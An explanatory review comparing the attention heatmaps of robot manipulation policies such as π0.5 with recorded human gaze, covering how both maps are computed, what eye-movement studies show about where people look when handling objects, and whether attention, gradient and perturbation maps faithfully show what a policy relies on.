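# Robot attention and human gaze in manipulation: whether they match, and what a mismatch shows

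## What is compared when a robot's attention is set beside human gaze?

Researchers who train robots to handle objects often use heatmaps to show what a robot has learned. A heatmap is a camera image with warm colours over the regions that carried the most weight in the robot's neural network. Psychologists make similar maps of human gaze by recording where people's eyes rest during a task. A small body of work now compares the two. The reasoning is that skilled people look at what a task requires, so a robot that has learned the task properly should give weight to the same things.

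In *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), people used a remote-controlled robot to put a cup on a plate. Each operator steered the robot's arms while watching the feed from one robot camera on a screen, and an eye tracker recorded where on the feed the operator was looking 300 times a second. The team trained a network on these demonstrations, and the network then controlled a robot doing the task alone. At every step, the network computes a number for each region of the camera image. These numbers, drawn as colours, form the robot's heatmap, and the operator's eye recordings are drawn the same way to form a second one. Both heatmaps are called attention, though they are produced in very different ways.

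### From camera image to attention weights

The network that drives the robot is a policy, a learned function that turns camera images, an instruction and readings from the robot's joints into movements. In the cup task, it outputs a chunk of 50 successive actions, and training adjusts the network until its chunks resemble what the human operators did in the same situation. Ordinary training of this kind includes no information about which parts of the image are useful, so the network can learn any weighting of the image that helps it reproduce the operators' movements.

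Most of the policies in this line of work are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which build on a network trained on large collections of images and text. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) counts a model as a VLA only if it takes both images and language as input, and excludes systems whose language component only selects from a set of ready-made skills. Early VLAs used a single image, while later ones such as π0 and π0.5 take three, according to *BFA++* (2026). π0.5 is the main model Pani and colleagues trained on their cups and plates.

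A VLA first cuts each image into small squares called patches. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) uses a 16 by 16 grid, which gives 256 patches per image. An image encoder then turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers, called a visual token. If there are several cameras, their tokens are joined end to end, as *ActPrune* (2026) describes for a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist. Three cameras with 256 patches each give 768 visual tokens. The model also receives the words of the instruction as tokens.

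The transformer, the type of network inside a VLA, then mixes information from all these tokens, and attention weights are the numbers that set the proportions of the mix. For one camera image the formula is

S = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

Here Q, the query, is a list of d numbers that summarises the instruction. K holds the keys, one list of d numbers for each patch. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and adding up the products gives that patch's score, which is high when the two lists are similar. Dividing by the square root of d stops the scores from growing just because the lists are long. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are all positive and sum to one. Suppose d is 64 and three patches, showing the cup, the plate and the wall, have raw scores of 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns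 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Attention weights must sum to one, so they are always relative. The network still produces a full set of them when the camera faces a blank wall, and if it weighted 256 patches equally, each would get about 0.4 per cent.

Colouring each patch by its weight produces one kind of saliency map. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) traces the term, which is older than transformers, to computer programs that used edges, colour and similar features to mark the parts of an image likely to catch a person's eye. Roboticists now use it for any heatmap meant to show how much each region of an image matters to a model's output. One policy can have many different saliency maps, because a transformer computes new weights in every layer and some saliency methods don't use attention weights.

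### From the eye to a gaze map

Unlike a camera sensor, the eye is sharpest and most sensitive to contrast at the centre of the retina, the fovea, and both abilities decline towards the edges (Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz, 2020, *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*). The fovea covers roughly the central two degrees of the visual field, a spot about two centimetres wide on a screen 60 centimetres away. The review *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* reports that the fovea makes up one per cent or less of the retina but accounts for half of the visual cortex. Peripheral vision, which covers the rest of the field, is blurrier and also subject to crowding, in which objects close together become hard to identify, although a general impression of texture survives.

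A person has to move their eyes to see detail in more than one place. The eyes jump about three times a second. These jumps, called saccades, last some 20 to 50 milliseconds, and the brain takes in little useful information during them. Between saccades, the eyes pause on one spot, usually for 200 to 300 milliseconds. This pause is called a fixation. These figures come from the review *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*.

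Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018), in *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers and found a wide range of definitions of "fixation". Some define it as a period when the eye is still, others as a period when the image of an object stays on the fovea. Someone who walks around a table while looking at a cup is fixating it only in the second sense, because their eyes keep turning in their head. The difference hardly matters for an operator seated at a screen, but it does matter for studies in which people wear eye-tracking glasses and move about a kitchen.

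A typical eye tracker shines infrared light at the eye and films it. The pupil appears dark and the reflection on the cornea bright, and software converts their positions into a point of gaze, after a calibration in which the person looks at a few markers in known places. Hooge, Hessels and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracker calibration*, put the usual error at about half a degree and attribute much of it to the pupil, whose centre shifts as it widens or narrows. Half a degree is about five millimetres on the operator's screen, 60 centimetres away. If the camera image is 32 centimetres wide on that screen, each of the 16 patches in a row is two centimetres wide, which is about as much as the fovea takes in. The tracker can therefore usually identify which patch the operator looked at, though it may be off by one.

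The eye tracker records overt attention, which is visible in where the eyes point. People can also attend covertly, concentrating on one thing while looking at another. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* recounts how Hermann von Helmholtz demonstrated this in the nineteenth century, in a dark room, with his gaze fixed on a pinhole of light. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes attention as something that can't be measured directly, with gaze as a stand-in. An operator may well look at the cup while keeping track of the plate out of the corner of an eye, in which case the tracker records only the cup.

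To put gaze on the policy's grid, Pani and colleagues place a small blurred spot at each recorded gaze point, pool the spots over a short stretch of time, add up the values inside each patch and divide by the total. The result is a gaze map of 256 numbers that sum to one, as the attention weights do. Pani and Yang had no eye recordings for their robot data, so they used synthetic gaze, the output of a model that predicts human fixations. Synthetic and recorded gaze are different kinds of evidence, even though their maps look the same. The same is true of gaze from someone operating the robot and gaze from someone watching a video of it, because the viewer doesn't have to get the grasp right.

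### One moving point, and every patch at once

The two maps now share a grid and a total, so they are easy to compare numerically, but the processes behind them have much less in common. A person sees sharply in only one spot at a time, so someone who looks at the wall loses the detail of the cup. *Look, Focus, Act* (Chuang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that sharp vision across the whole visual field would require a primary visual cortex about a thousand times larger. A policy receives all 768 patches at once, all equally sharp. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of patches but does not depend on where the attention weights fall, so a policy can put weight on the wall without losing sharpness elsewhere.

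Human gaze and robot attention also differ in timing. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) describes people as gathering visual information "just in time". They fixate an object when the current step calls for it, use what they have seen, and retain little of it. A typical VLA, according to *AVA-VLA* (2025), predicts its action from the current observation alone, so it has to get from one set of images what a person collects over several fixations. In a given frame, the operator may be looking at the cup while the policy's attention is divided between cup and plate, without either being wrong. Pani and Yang reduce this problem by averaging the gaze maps of neighbouring frames, which brings the next target into the map but makes it less precise about when a person would have looked at that target.

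Operators in *GazeAct* could switch between three camera views but saw only one at a time, whereas the policy receives all three. There is therefore no recorded human gaze for the two hidden views. Pani and colleagues calculate where the gaze point would fall in them, using depth, the positions of the cameras and matching image features. This succeeded for 79.4 per cent of the targets in the left wrist camera and 71.0 per cent in the right one. For the rest, about a quarter of the gaze points in the wrist views, they use the centre of the image by default.

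The word "attention" may not mean the same thing for robots and people. Lindsay likens networks that sample one part of an image after another to overt attention, and networks that re-weight an image they already hold in full to covert attention. Self-attention, which transformers rely on, is less like biological attention. For tasks that unfold in time, the closest parallel Lindsay offers is priming, where one stimulus changes how a person processes the next. The usual comparison is therefore between a person's overt attention and something in the robot's policy that at best resembles covert attention.

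Two experiments bear on whether policies use what people leave to peripheral vision. Pani and Yang trained a policy on images that were sharp only around the predicted gaze point. It succeeded 78.5 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks in which the robot must pick out an object by its location, compared with 85.9 per cent with ordinary images. They suspect that the policy had relied on peripheral context such as the shape of the table, but the image encoder had originally been trained on sharp images, which could explain part of the drop. Chuang and colleagues trained their encoder on foveated images from the start, dividing each image into 20 patches, small near the gaze point and large at the edges, instead of 324 uniform ones. Their policy learned from the recorded gaze of people who operated the robot through a virtual-reality headset, and it predicted its own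 gaze point when it ran. It needed 94 per cent less computation to process the images, largely kept its performance, and did better on some tasks that demand precision. A policy can evidently work with something like a fovea, but one without a fovea does not need to concentrate its attention in one place and may benefit from spreading it more widely.

### What agreement and mismatch are supposed to show

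Researchers would like to draw two conclusions from the comparison. The first is that a policy whose attention map agrees with human gaze represents the task roughly as people do. Pani and Yang, for example, write that closer alignment with gaze reflects "a more task-aware perceptual representation". The second is that a policy whose map highlights places where no competent person would look must be relying on the wrong cue.

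A wrong cue like this is a shortcut, something that predicts the right action in the training data but that the task doesn't depend on. If the plate stands just left of a blue bowl in every demonstration, a network could learn to carry the cup to the left of the bowl. It would reproduce the demonstrations perfectly but put the cup on the bare table once someone moved the plate. Pani and colleagues tested roughly this type of change in trials where they moved the cup and plate, altered nearby objects or added new ones. Their ordinary policy, trained without gaze, succeeded in 25 of 50 familiar trials and 14 of 50 changed ones. A shortcut would produce such a drop, but so would a plate in a spot that is awkward for the arm or a new object that looks like a cup, and the success rates alone are not enough to identify the cause.

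A heatmap of a robot's attention can show whether the model relies on an object, such as a cup, only if the map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model's output depends on. To test a map that highlights the cup, someone can paint the cup out of the image, or shift it by ten centimetres, and run the policy again. If the gripper heads for the same place as before, the map was unfaithful. A map can also be unfaithful by missing an object that matters, as when the plate stays dark but the movement changes whenever the plate moves. Lindsay warns that attention weights do not always explain a model's behaviour in the way people expect.

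If the robot's attention map does not faithfully reflect what the policy uses, it can agree with the operator's gaze while the policy still relies on the bowl. Gaps in the human gaze map further weaken the inference from a mismatch to a shortcut. The operator may have attended to the plate without looking at it, or remembered it from a second earlier, and in either case the gaze map would not mark the plate. A policy that puts weight on the plate at that moment disagrees with the gaze map even though it is using the right cue.

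## Where do competent people look when they handle objects?

For most of the twentieth century, researchers recorded eye movements mainly in people who sat still, for instance while reading. The head-mounted eye trackers of the 1980s first allowed them to follow people through active tasks such as preparing food, as Land recounts in *Eye movements and the control of actions in everyday life* (2006). People now judge a robot's heatmap against the recordings made since then.

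### Gaze stays with the task

*The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities* (Land, Mennie and Rusted, 1999) reports on three people who were filmed making a cup of tea in a small university kitchen. One of them has the same initials as Land and may be him. All three had seen the kitchen once before, but the team had since moved the kettle, teapot and other things, so everyone had to search a little. A headband camera filmed both the scene and the eye, and gave the direction of gaze to within about one degree. A second camera filmed the person from across the room. The team went through about 36,000 frames one by one, noting what the eyes and hands were doing.

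Making tea took about four minutes and consisted of 40 to 50 separate acts, such as lifting the kettle or fitting its lid. An act with no waiting lasted 3.3 seconds on average, and people made about seven fixations during it, nearly all on the object involved. Fewer than 5 per cent of fixations during an act went to irrelevant parts of the scene. Between acts, people also searched for things, and one person twice looked out of the window while the tap water warmed up.

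Sometimes the relevance of a fixation became clear only later. One man looked twice at a spot that seemed unrelated to the kettle, then put the lid down there. Someone who saw only a single frame of him looking there would have called it a stray glance, and someone who judges a robot's heatmap from a single frame could make the same mistake.

The team also tried to work out what each fixation was for, and distinguished four functions: locating an object for later use, directing the hand to a place, guiding two objects towards each other (such as a lid and a kettle) and checking a state such as the water level. While one person filled the kettle and switched it on, 32 of 80 fixations clearly had one of these functions. Another 25 or so were more loosely connected with the action, and most of the rest explored parts of objects that the person was not using. So people very often fixate the right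 object, but it's much harder to show that they needed what they saw there. People hardly ever looked at something just because it was big or bright. Land and colleagues contrast this with free viewing of pictures, where such features do attract the eye.

Laboratory tasks show more precisely where people look. *Active Collisions in Altered Gravity Reveal Eye-Hand Coordination Strategies* (White, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which people carried a bar past an obstacle to a target. They looked almost exclusively at places critical for the task, such as points of possible contact.

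The nine people in that experiment each bit on a plate that kept their head still. They gripped an eight-centimetre bar by one end, steered the other end around the obstacle, pressed a switch with it and put the bar back. Of their fixations, 82 per cent fell within three degrees of one of five places: the grip point, the tip of the bar, the protruding part of the obstacle, the switch, and the surface where the bar came to rest. They looked at the tip and the obstacle only in some trials, but in almost every trial they looked at the grip point, the switch and the surface, where contact was about to happen. When they looked at the switch, their gaze centred on a point about seven millimetres away from it, in empty air, so some valid fixations would fall on the background in a camera image.

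People copying a pattern of coloured blocks show a similar result. White and colleagues describe a study by Pelz and collaborators in which people picked up blocks and arranged them to match a nearby model. People used their fixations to gather information about the pattern for the hand movements that followed. In related block-copying work cited by Land and colleagues, people made a new fixation with every action, whether they were choosing a block, checking its colour or finding its place.

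More recent studies use synchronized eye and motion tracking instead of frame-by-frame judgement. Lavoie (2017), in *Exploring Normative Eye Movement Patterns in Functional Tasks*, had people move a pasta box between a side table and two shelves, and cups of beads over a partition. Software divided every movement into reaching, grasping, transporting and releasing. People spent about three quarters of the time looking at the hand, the place where it was acting, or the place where it would act next. The remaining quarter includes saccades, blinks, head turns and lost data, so it is best read as an upper limit on irrelevant looking and is not directly comparable with the 5 per cent in the tea study.

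### The eyes arrive early

In the tea study, the first saccade to an object came 0.56 seconds before the first sign that the hand was moving towards it. The eyes moved on to the next object 0.61 seconds before the hands had finished with the current one. *Coordinating Vision and Action* also puts the usual lead in natural tasks at about half a second, but reports that the timing differs between making tea and making sandwiches, even though the two jobs have similar constraints.

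Studies have measured the lead up to different moments, though half a second is a convenient figure. Land and colleagues measure it up to when the hand sets off, and Lavoie up to when the hand arrives. In *Gaze and Movement Assessment (GaMA)*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2019) measure it up to the end of the grasp. They compared 20 adults from the original research on the pasta box and cups with 20 new participants, who did the same tasks at another site with other equipment. White and colleagues had seven people strike a target with a held object on an aircraft that produced spells of weightlessness, and measured the lead up to the impact.

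| Source | Task | Lead measured up to | Average lead in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and colleagues | Making tea | Hand starts to move | 0.56 |
| Lavoie | Pasta box | Hand arrives | 0.37 |
| Lavoie | Cups | Hand arrives | 0.53 |
| Williams and colleagues, original group | Pasta box | End of grasp | 0.55 to 0.62 |
| Williams and colleagues, original group | Cups | End of grasp | 0.57 to 0.93 |
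| Williams and colleagues, new group | Pasta box | End of grasp | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| Williams and colleagues, new group | Cups | End of grasp | 0.61 to 1.21 |
| White and colleagues | Striking a target | Impact | 0.24 |

The lead also varies a lot from one act to the next. For the three tea-makers, its standard deviation was between 0.57 and 0.97 seconds, at least as large as the average lead. If a researcher shifts every gaze map by half a second to line it up with the hand, many individual frames will still be misaligned, even though the shift is right on average.

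The eyes' lead seems to depend on having a plan. While one tea-maker was putting the lid on a full kettle, someone pointed out that he was making tea for only one person. His body, eyes and hands all changed course within a tenth of a second of each other, so the eyes briefly had no lead.

People's gaze tends to leave a place when something happens there. In the bar experiment, gaze left the grip point a median of 0.16 seconds before the finger touched the bar, and left the switch at about the moment the switch was released. The original group in Williams and colleagues looked away from the box or cup within about 0.1 seconds of the end of the grasp. They then looked at where they were going to put it until 0.15 to 0.34 seconds after they began to let go.

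This suggests that a person doing the robot's task of putting a cup on a plate by hand would look at the cup until the grasp was secure, and then at the plate. But if the robot carried out 50 actions a second, each of the policy's 50-action chunks would last one second. That is long enough to include both the end of the grasp and the start of the move to the plate, which is a further reason for the policy to use the cup and the plate together.

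### Which part of the object people look at

When someone picks up a small object between finger and thumb, the two digits have to reach different points at nearly the same time, but the eyes can only point at one. In most experiments, people look near the point where the index finger will land. Voudouris, Smeets and Brenner (2016) confirmed this in *Fixation Biases towards the Index Finger in Almost-Natural Grasping*. They ran seven small experiments with 14 people in all, who stood at a table and picked up a wooden block or a foam ball.

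It is still unclear why people tend to look at the index finger's landing point. One idea was that the index finger needs more guidance because it usually takes a more curved path. According to Voudouris and colleagues, *Why do the eyes prefer the index finger?* tested this by having people start from a position where the thumb had to take the curved path, and they still looked at the index finger's landing point. Cavina-Pratesi and Hesse, who wrote that paper, suggested instead that the bias arises because the index finger tends to touch the object first. That couldn't explain the bias in the seven experiments. The most likely reason in those experiments was that the index finger landed out of sight behind the object, where unexpected problems were most likely. But earlier studies had found the same bias when both landing points were in full view.

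The bias also depends on the object. Desanghere and Marotta (2015), in *The influence of object shape and center of mass*, asked 14 students to pick up rectangular blocks and irregular, rounded shapes with the same maximum height and width. With the irregular shapes, people looked closer to the middle, about 2.0 centimetres above the centre compared with 2.4 for the blocks, and the link between gaze and the index finger was weaker. Desanghere and Marotta suggest that a more central gaze lets a person monitor the landing points of finger and thumb together. If so, people sometimes look at a spot that neither digit will touch because it gives them a good view of both landing points.

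*The hand grasps the center* (Juravle, Velasco and colleagues, 2015) measured grasping and gaze in different people. It used wooden objects shaped like deodorant cans, 19 centimetres tall, with a dent near the top, middle or bottom. In one experiment, 51 participants grasped the objects with no eye tracker running, and they took hold slightly above the middle wherever the dent was. In the other, 29 participants looked at photographs of such objects for 2.5 seconds each without grasping anything. Their gaze tended to go first to the cap and stayed there longest. The result shows that where people look on a picture of an object is a poor guide to where others grasp the real thing, but not whether people look at the cap when they are about to pick the object up.

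How much these details matter when comparing people with a robot depends on the camera. If an overhead camera covers 80 centimetres of table, each of the 16 patches in a row spans five centimetres, so the landing points of finger and thumb on a small block may well fall in the same patch. In a close-up from the robot's wrist camera, they could be several patches apart. A person's preference for the index finger also may not carry over to a gripper with two identical jaws.

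### What people handle without looking at it

Land and colleagues found that people making tea rarely looked at their own hands, or looked again at an object once a hand had touched it. One person put a hand on the cold tap, then watched the water run into the kettle for ten seconds, adjusting the flow several times without looking at the tap again. The same person lifted the lid off the teapot while turning and looking around the room.

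In the bar experiment, too, nobody looked at the hand or the moving bar. In the pasta box and cup tasks, people sometimes did look at their hands. Across both groups in Williams and colleagues, people looked at their empty hand in fewer than a quarter of reaches, and usually far fewer. But when they carried something, they looked at the hand and its load between 0.3 and 0.9 times per trip. These looks were short, taking up about 8 per cent of the transport time according to Lavoie. Some may be accidental, because the hand and its load can pass through the spot where the person is already looking.

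People can look away from an object they are holding because they can feel it. *Coding and use of tactile signals from the fingertips* (Johansson and Flanagan, 2009) reviews how the brain uses signals from nerve endings in the fingertips to monitor a task. According to *Control strategies in object manipulation tasks* (Flanagan, Bowman and Johansson, 2006), a contact produces signals in several senses at once, which the brain can compare with what it expected. A policy that works from camera images, an instruction and joint readings has no sense of touch. It may have to check by sight whether the cup is still in the gripper, so attention to a held object could differ from human gaze and still be useful to the robot.

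Memory accounts for other gaps. One tea-maker had seen the box of sweeteners during an earlier search, 68 seconds before he needed it. He then found it in three saccades, the first covering 70 degrees and landing just below the right shelf. When he put the box back five seconds later, he looked straight at the exact spot it had come from. He had also seen the milk before, but he went to the wrong fridge first and needed 14 saccades to find it. These are single incidents, but they suggest that people remember an object's rough location for about a minute and its exact location for only a few seconds.

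In some trials of the bar experiment, people had to keep their eyes on a small light and do the whole task using peripheral vision. They gripped the bar as efficiently as when they could move their eyes freely. However, they reached for the switch less accurately, and the bar hit the obstacle in 14 per cent of trials, which never happened with free eye movement. Many remarked on how much concentration the task took. Memory probably helped, since the positions of the objects hardly changed between trials. Even so, people can evidently do most of a simple manipulation task without looking directly at any of the objects, and looking mainly prevents occasional errors.

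When people are free to look anywhere, a fixation on an obstacle is good evidence that the obstacle matters to them at that moment, but the lack of a fixation is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Skill and the feel of the hand

In most of these studies, "competent" means an ordinary adult doing something easy. Nobody tested how skilled the tea-makers were. The clearest evidence that gaze depends on skill comes from people learning to use an unfamiliar tool.

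One such experiment, by Sailer, Flanagan and Johansson, gave people a new two-handed device for moving a cursor to targets on a screen. They could learn to use it within 20 minutes, in three stages summarised in *On the nature of eye-hand coordination in natural steering behavior* (Navarro, Hernout and colleagues, 2020). At first people performed poorly, and their eyes followed the cursor with occasional glances at the target. As they improved, their gaze still tracked the cursor but began to run ahead of it. Eventually they stopped looking at the cursor and looked straight at the next target. The Flanagan Lab's *Eye-hand coordination during motor learning* hypothesises that following the cursor early on helps people learn how their hand movements relate to what they see, so watching the tool may be useful for beginners.

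*On the Visuomotor Behavior of Amputees and Able-Bodied People During Grasping* (Gregori, Cognolato and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that users of prosthetic hands similarly look back and forth between the object and the hand more than other people do, and that in one small case study they did not use their gaze to plan the next action. This is probably because most prostheses don't let them feel what the hand is doing. Able-bodied people who wear a simulated prosthesis also watch it more, and people watch it less as they get used to it.

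Gregori and colleagues separated the effect of the prosthesis from the effect of losing a hand. They asked 14 people who had lost a forearm to grasp household objects without a prosthesis, as though the missing limb were still there, and 30 able-bodied people to do the same tasks normally. Both groups looked at the object more than half a second before the grasp, and their gaze was very similar overall. Losing a hand had evidently left gaze largely unchanged, so the extra looks at a prosthesis are more likely to come from the device itself, which is unfamiliar and gives no sense of touch. *A scoping review of eye tracking metrics used to assess visuomotor behaviours* reports that the gaze of prosthesis users is consistent from study to study, although most of the studies used fairly simple, seated tasks.

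Brain damage can leave a person's gaze looking more competent than their actions. In *The eyes have it*, Forde, Rusted and colleagues recorded the eye movements of FK, a patient whose everyday actions had become badly disorganised, while he made tea. Many aspects of his eye movements were fairly normal, but he lacked the advance glances that healthy people make at objects they are about to use, and he looked more often at irrelevant things. This suggests that, when comparing robots with people, the timing of gaze may be a better measure of competence than a map pooled over a whole task, in which FK's gaze might not look very unusual.

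### Operating a robot, or only watching

Much of the gaze data that robotics researchers collect comes from people operating a robot from a distance. These people are skilled at handling everyday objects, but not necessarily at using the controls. They see the scene through cameras, and they can't feel the gripper close unless the equipment relays touch. The prosthesis and cursor studies suggest that they will watch the gripper more than they would watch their own hand, at least until they have had practice, though this is a fairly direct inference from other devices. Aronson, Santini and colleagues (2018), in *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, recorded people who shared control of a robot arm with software, and found that their gaze resembled that of people who handle objects directly in some ways and differed in others.

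If operators do watch the gripper, a policy trained on their gaze would learn to attend to it too. That might suit a robot without a sense of touch, but it would be wrong to say that the policy attends to the places skilled people look when they use their hands. It would help if researchers who record operators reported how much practice each one had.

People who only watch don't need their eyes to guide their hands. Navarro and colleagues studied this difference in driving, where the hands on the wheel follow the eyes much as they do in manipulation. In a simulator, 18 people drove a winding road twice, once steering themselves and once in a car that steered itself while the wheel stayed still. The overall correlation between gaze direction and steering was about the same in both drives, but people looked further ahead in time when the car steered. Their eyes were 0.25 seconds ahead of the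 wheel when they steered (the paper's discussion says 0.35) and 0.66 seconds ahead of what the wheel would have done when the car steered. Within individual bends, the correlation was 0.25 when people steered and 0.15 when the car did.

So spectators looked at much the same things, but earlier and with a looser connection to the action. The difference between spectators and actors could be larger in manipulation, because someone watching a video of a kitchen counter has more choice about where to look than a driver on a road. An experiment that Desanghere and Marotta describe gives a hint that the difference at least exists in grasping. People's first fixation on a simple shape fell near its centre of mass whether they were going to grasp it or only look at it, but their second fixation was higher, towards the landing point of the index finger, when they were going to grasp it.

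### How far people agree

Different people look at the same objects in roughly the same order. While filling the kettle, the three tea-makers made 7 to 12 fixations on the kettle, 2 to 4 on the lid and 3 or 4 on the taps. Their eyes led their hands by 0.43, 0.57 and 0.68 seconds on average, but the differences between them were too small to be statistically significant with so few people.

The two groups of 20 in Williams and colleagues are a better test. The researchers calculated the share of each movement phase that people spent looking at the place where the hand was acting. The group averages never differed by more than 14 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant. The groups differed more in timing. The new group had practiced less and was slower, taking 11.8 seconds for the pasta box task compared with 8.8 for the original group. In that task, the new group's eyes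 also reached the box significantly earlier relative to the end of the grasp.

Averages for 20 people can agree well even when individuals differ. In the second of the four cup movements, the original group looked at the cup for an average of 93 per cent of the reach, with a standard deviation of only 7 points between people. During the grasp in the fourth movement, the average was 78 per cent and the standard deviation was 22 points, so two people picked at random could easily differ by 20 points or more.

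People differ even more in the exact spot they look at. In *Gaze when reaching to grasp a glass* (2018), most participants looked slightly towards the place where they would use the glass next, but the effects on gaze were inconsistent between people, and even for the same people across the study's two experiments. It is reasonable to expect a robot's heatmap to match which objects people look at and in what order, but a mismatch of a few centimetres or a few tenths of a second is well within the range of what competent people do.

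## How is a policy's attention extracted, and does it show what the action depends on?

A policy's attention at any moment consists of thousands of sets of weights. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of π0.5 in which the action expert, the part that produces movements, has 18 layers. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk of 50 actions over ten denoising steps. It computes new attention weights for each action's token in every layer at every step, so one chunk involves 9,000 sets of weights. The true number is several times higher because each layer has several attention heads that compute separate weights.

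To draw a heatmap, a researcher has to pick from these sets or average them.

### Choices behind a heatmap

The query in the formula given earlier summarised the instruction, but many heatmaps use the action tokens as queries instead. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) draw both kinds of heatmap. They take attention from the action tokens to show which regions the policy uses to produce movements, and attention from the instruction tokens to show how words connect to parts of the image.

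*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of attention measured from the words that name the target. The team changed π0.5's instruction from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce and left the scene as it was. Attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped the tomato sauce both times. This is a single example, and the team does not claim that the attention caused the mistake. Such a map can suggest that the policy has failed to link a word to its object, but it doesn't show which image patches guided the gripper.

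Averaging attention over the action tokens probably loses little. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reports that all the actions in a chunk attend to the same image and language tokens with nearly identical weights. This also means that each chunk has, in effect, only one attention map, so a heatmap can show attention moving, for example, from a cup to a plate only between chunks.

The choice of layer matters more. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filled in the target object with the image's average colour and measured how much the action tokens' vectors changed in each layer, relative to their original length. In π0.5, the change grew from the early to the middle layers and shrank in the late ones. A large change doesn't prove that the policy uses the object well, but the result suggests that a heatmap from the last layers could miss much of the object's influence. In *GRAF-VLA*,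 Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) found that attention averaged over the early layers of another VLA, Evo-1, picked out important patches better than attention averaged over all its layers.

When a policy uses several cameras, it divides one set of attention weights among all their views. If a researcher rescales each camera's map separately, a view that received 2 per cent of the weight looks as vivid as one that received 60 per cent.

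*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) describes its extraction method in unusually complete detail. It averages the attention weights over heads, 16 action tokens, ten denoising steps and the recorded layers, then scales each camera's map to sum to one. Next, it subtracts the policy's average map over 100 reference frames and discards negative values. Finally, it divides by the 99th percentile, caps the result at one and raises it to the power of 0.6.

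Subtracting the average removes patches that are bright in every frame, but it would also remove the gripper if the policy always attended to it in the same place. Raising values to the power of 0.6 brightens faint areas, turning 0.1 into 0.25. The finished map therefore shows where attention is higher than usual for that policy, with small differences enlarged, but it shows little about how much total attention a region received.

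### Gradient maps and perturbation maps

Other heatmaps use gradients to measure how the image affects the output. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes very slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all patches. However, a very slight change may have no effect even when a large one would. For example, if a policy already detects a cup with high confidence, making the cup a little fainter may not alter the movement.

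Integrated gradients reduce this problem. The method starts from a corrupted version of the image and moves to the original in small steps, computing the gradient at each step. A patch's score is its average gradient multiplied by the difference between its original and corrupted vectors. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to robots that find their way through buildings. Its maps were more diffuse than maps made by blurring parts of the image, and their brightest areas overlapped less with regions that people had marked as important. But a map that agrees better with people does not necessarily give a more accurate picture of what the network relies on.

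Agrawal and colleagues multiply each attention weight by its gradient, which estimates how strongly the output depends on that weight, and keep only the positive products. They then average over heads, layers and denoising steps, giving more weight to heads and layers where the gradients indicate a larger effect. They define the output as the sum of the squares of the action decoder's values. A patch that changed the direction of the movement but not this sum would score low, even though it could determine whether the gripper reaches the cup.

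One study compared a gradient map with a plain attention map on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks. The first test hid the 20 per cent of image patches that each map ranked highest, at single moments. This shifted the predicted actions by 14.75 units with the gradient map and 15.12 with the attention map, while hiding the whole image shifted them by 27.57. The two maps were about equally good by this test. When the robot acted on the masked images, the gradient map did clearly better on Meta-World, though not consistently on LIBERO.

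To make a perturbation map, the researcher paints out each region of the image in turn, as in the test with the cup, and records how far the predicted movement shifts. This requires no gradients. For example, covering the cup might shift the planned gripper position by eight centimetres, covering the plate by three, and covering the wall by almost nothing. The map shows these distances for every region. *ActGaze* (2026) traces the use of this method on learned policies to Greydanus and colleagues, who applied it to agents that play Atari games.

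Makowski and colleagues hide groups of patches and give each patch the average effect of hiding the groups that included it. This procedure, called the Interventional Significance Score, avoids the 768 extra runs that hiding 768 patches one at a time would take for a single moment.

A policy such as π0.5 also starts from random numbers, so its movements differ a little even when the image stays the same. Agrawal et al. and Zheng et al. therefore start both runs of a comparison from the same random numbers, but some variation remains. When Zheng et al. repeated whole sets of trials with the same policy, 7 to 11 per cent of trials changed between success and failure, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order.

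How a region is hidden can matter as much as which region it is. When Shi and colleagues painted over the gripper in the colour of the background, π0.5's average success on LIBERO fell by 53 percentage points. When they painted it black, success fell by only 7 points, probably because a black gripper still has the outline of a gripper. Hiding a cup in one camera's image may also have no effect because another camera still shows it. A low score in a perturbation map then means that the policy could do without that view, not that it ignores the cup.

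### The dispute over attention as explanation

Doubts about attention maps became prominent in research on language. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in text models often agreed poorly with gradient measures of which words mattered. They could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a second set of weights does not make the first meaningless, since a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. They proposed tests of when the weights are informative.

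Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient maps and other saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the parameters of trained image classifiers with random ones. A map that reflects what a network has learned should then change drastically. Plain gradient maps did change, but some other popular methods produced nearly the same picture as before, much as a program that only traces edges would.

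Researchers had often used heatmaps to infer the strategies of agents that play video games. Atrey and colleagues (2020) tested such inferences by altering the games, for instance by moving the bricks in Breakout, and the results did not support many of them. They recommended using heatmaps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

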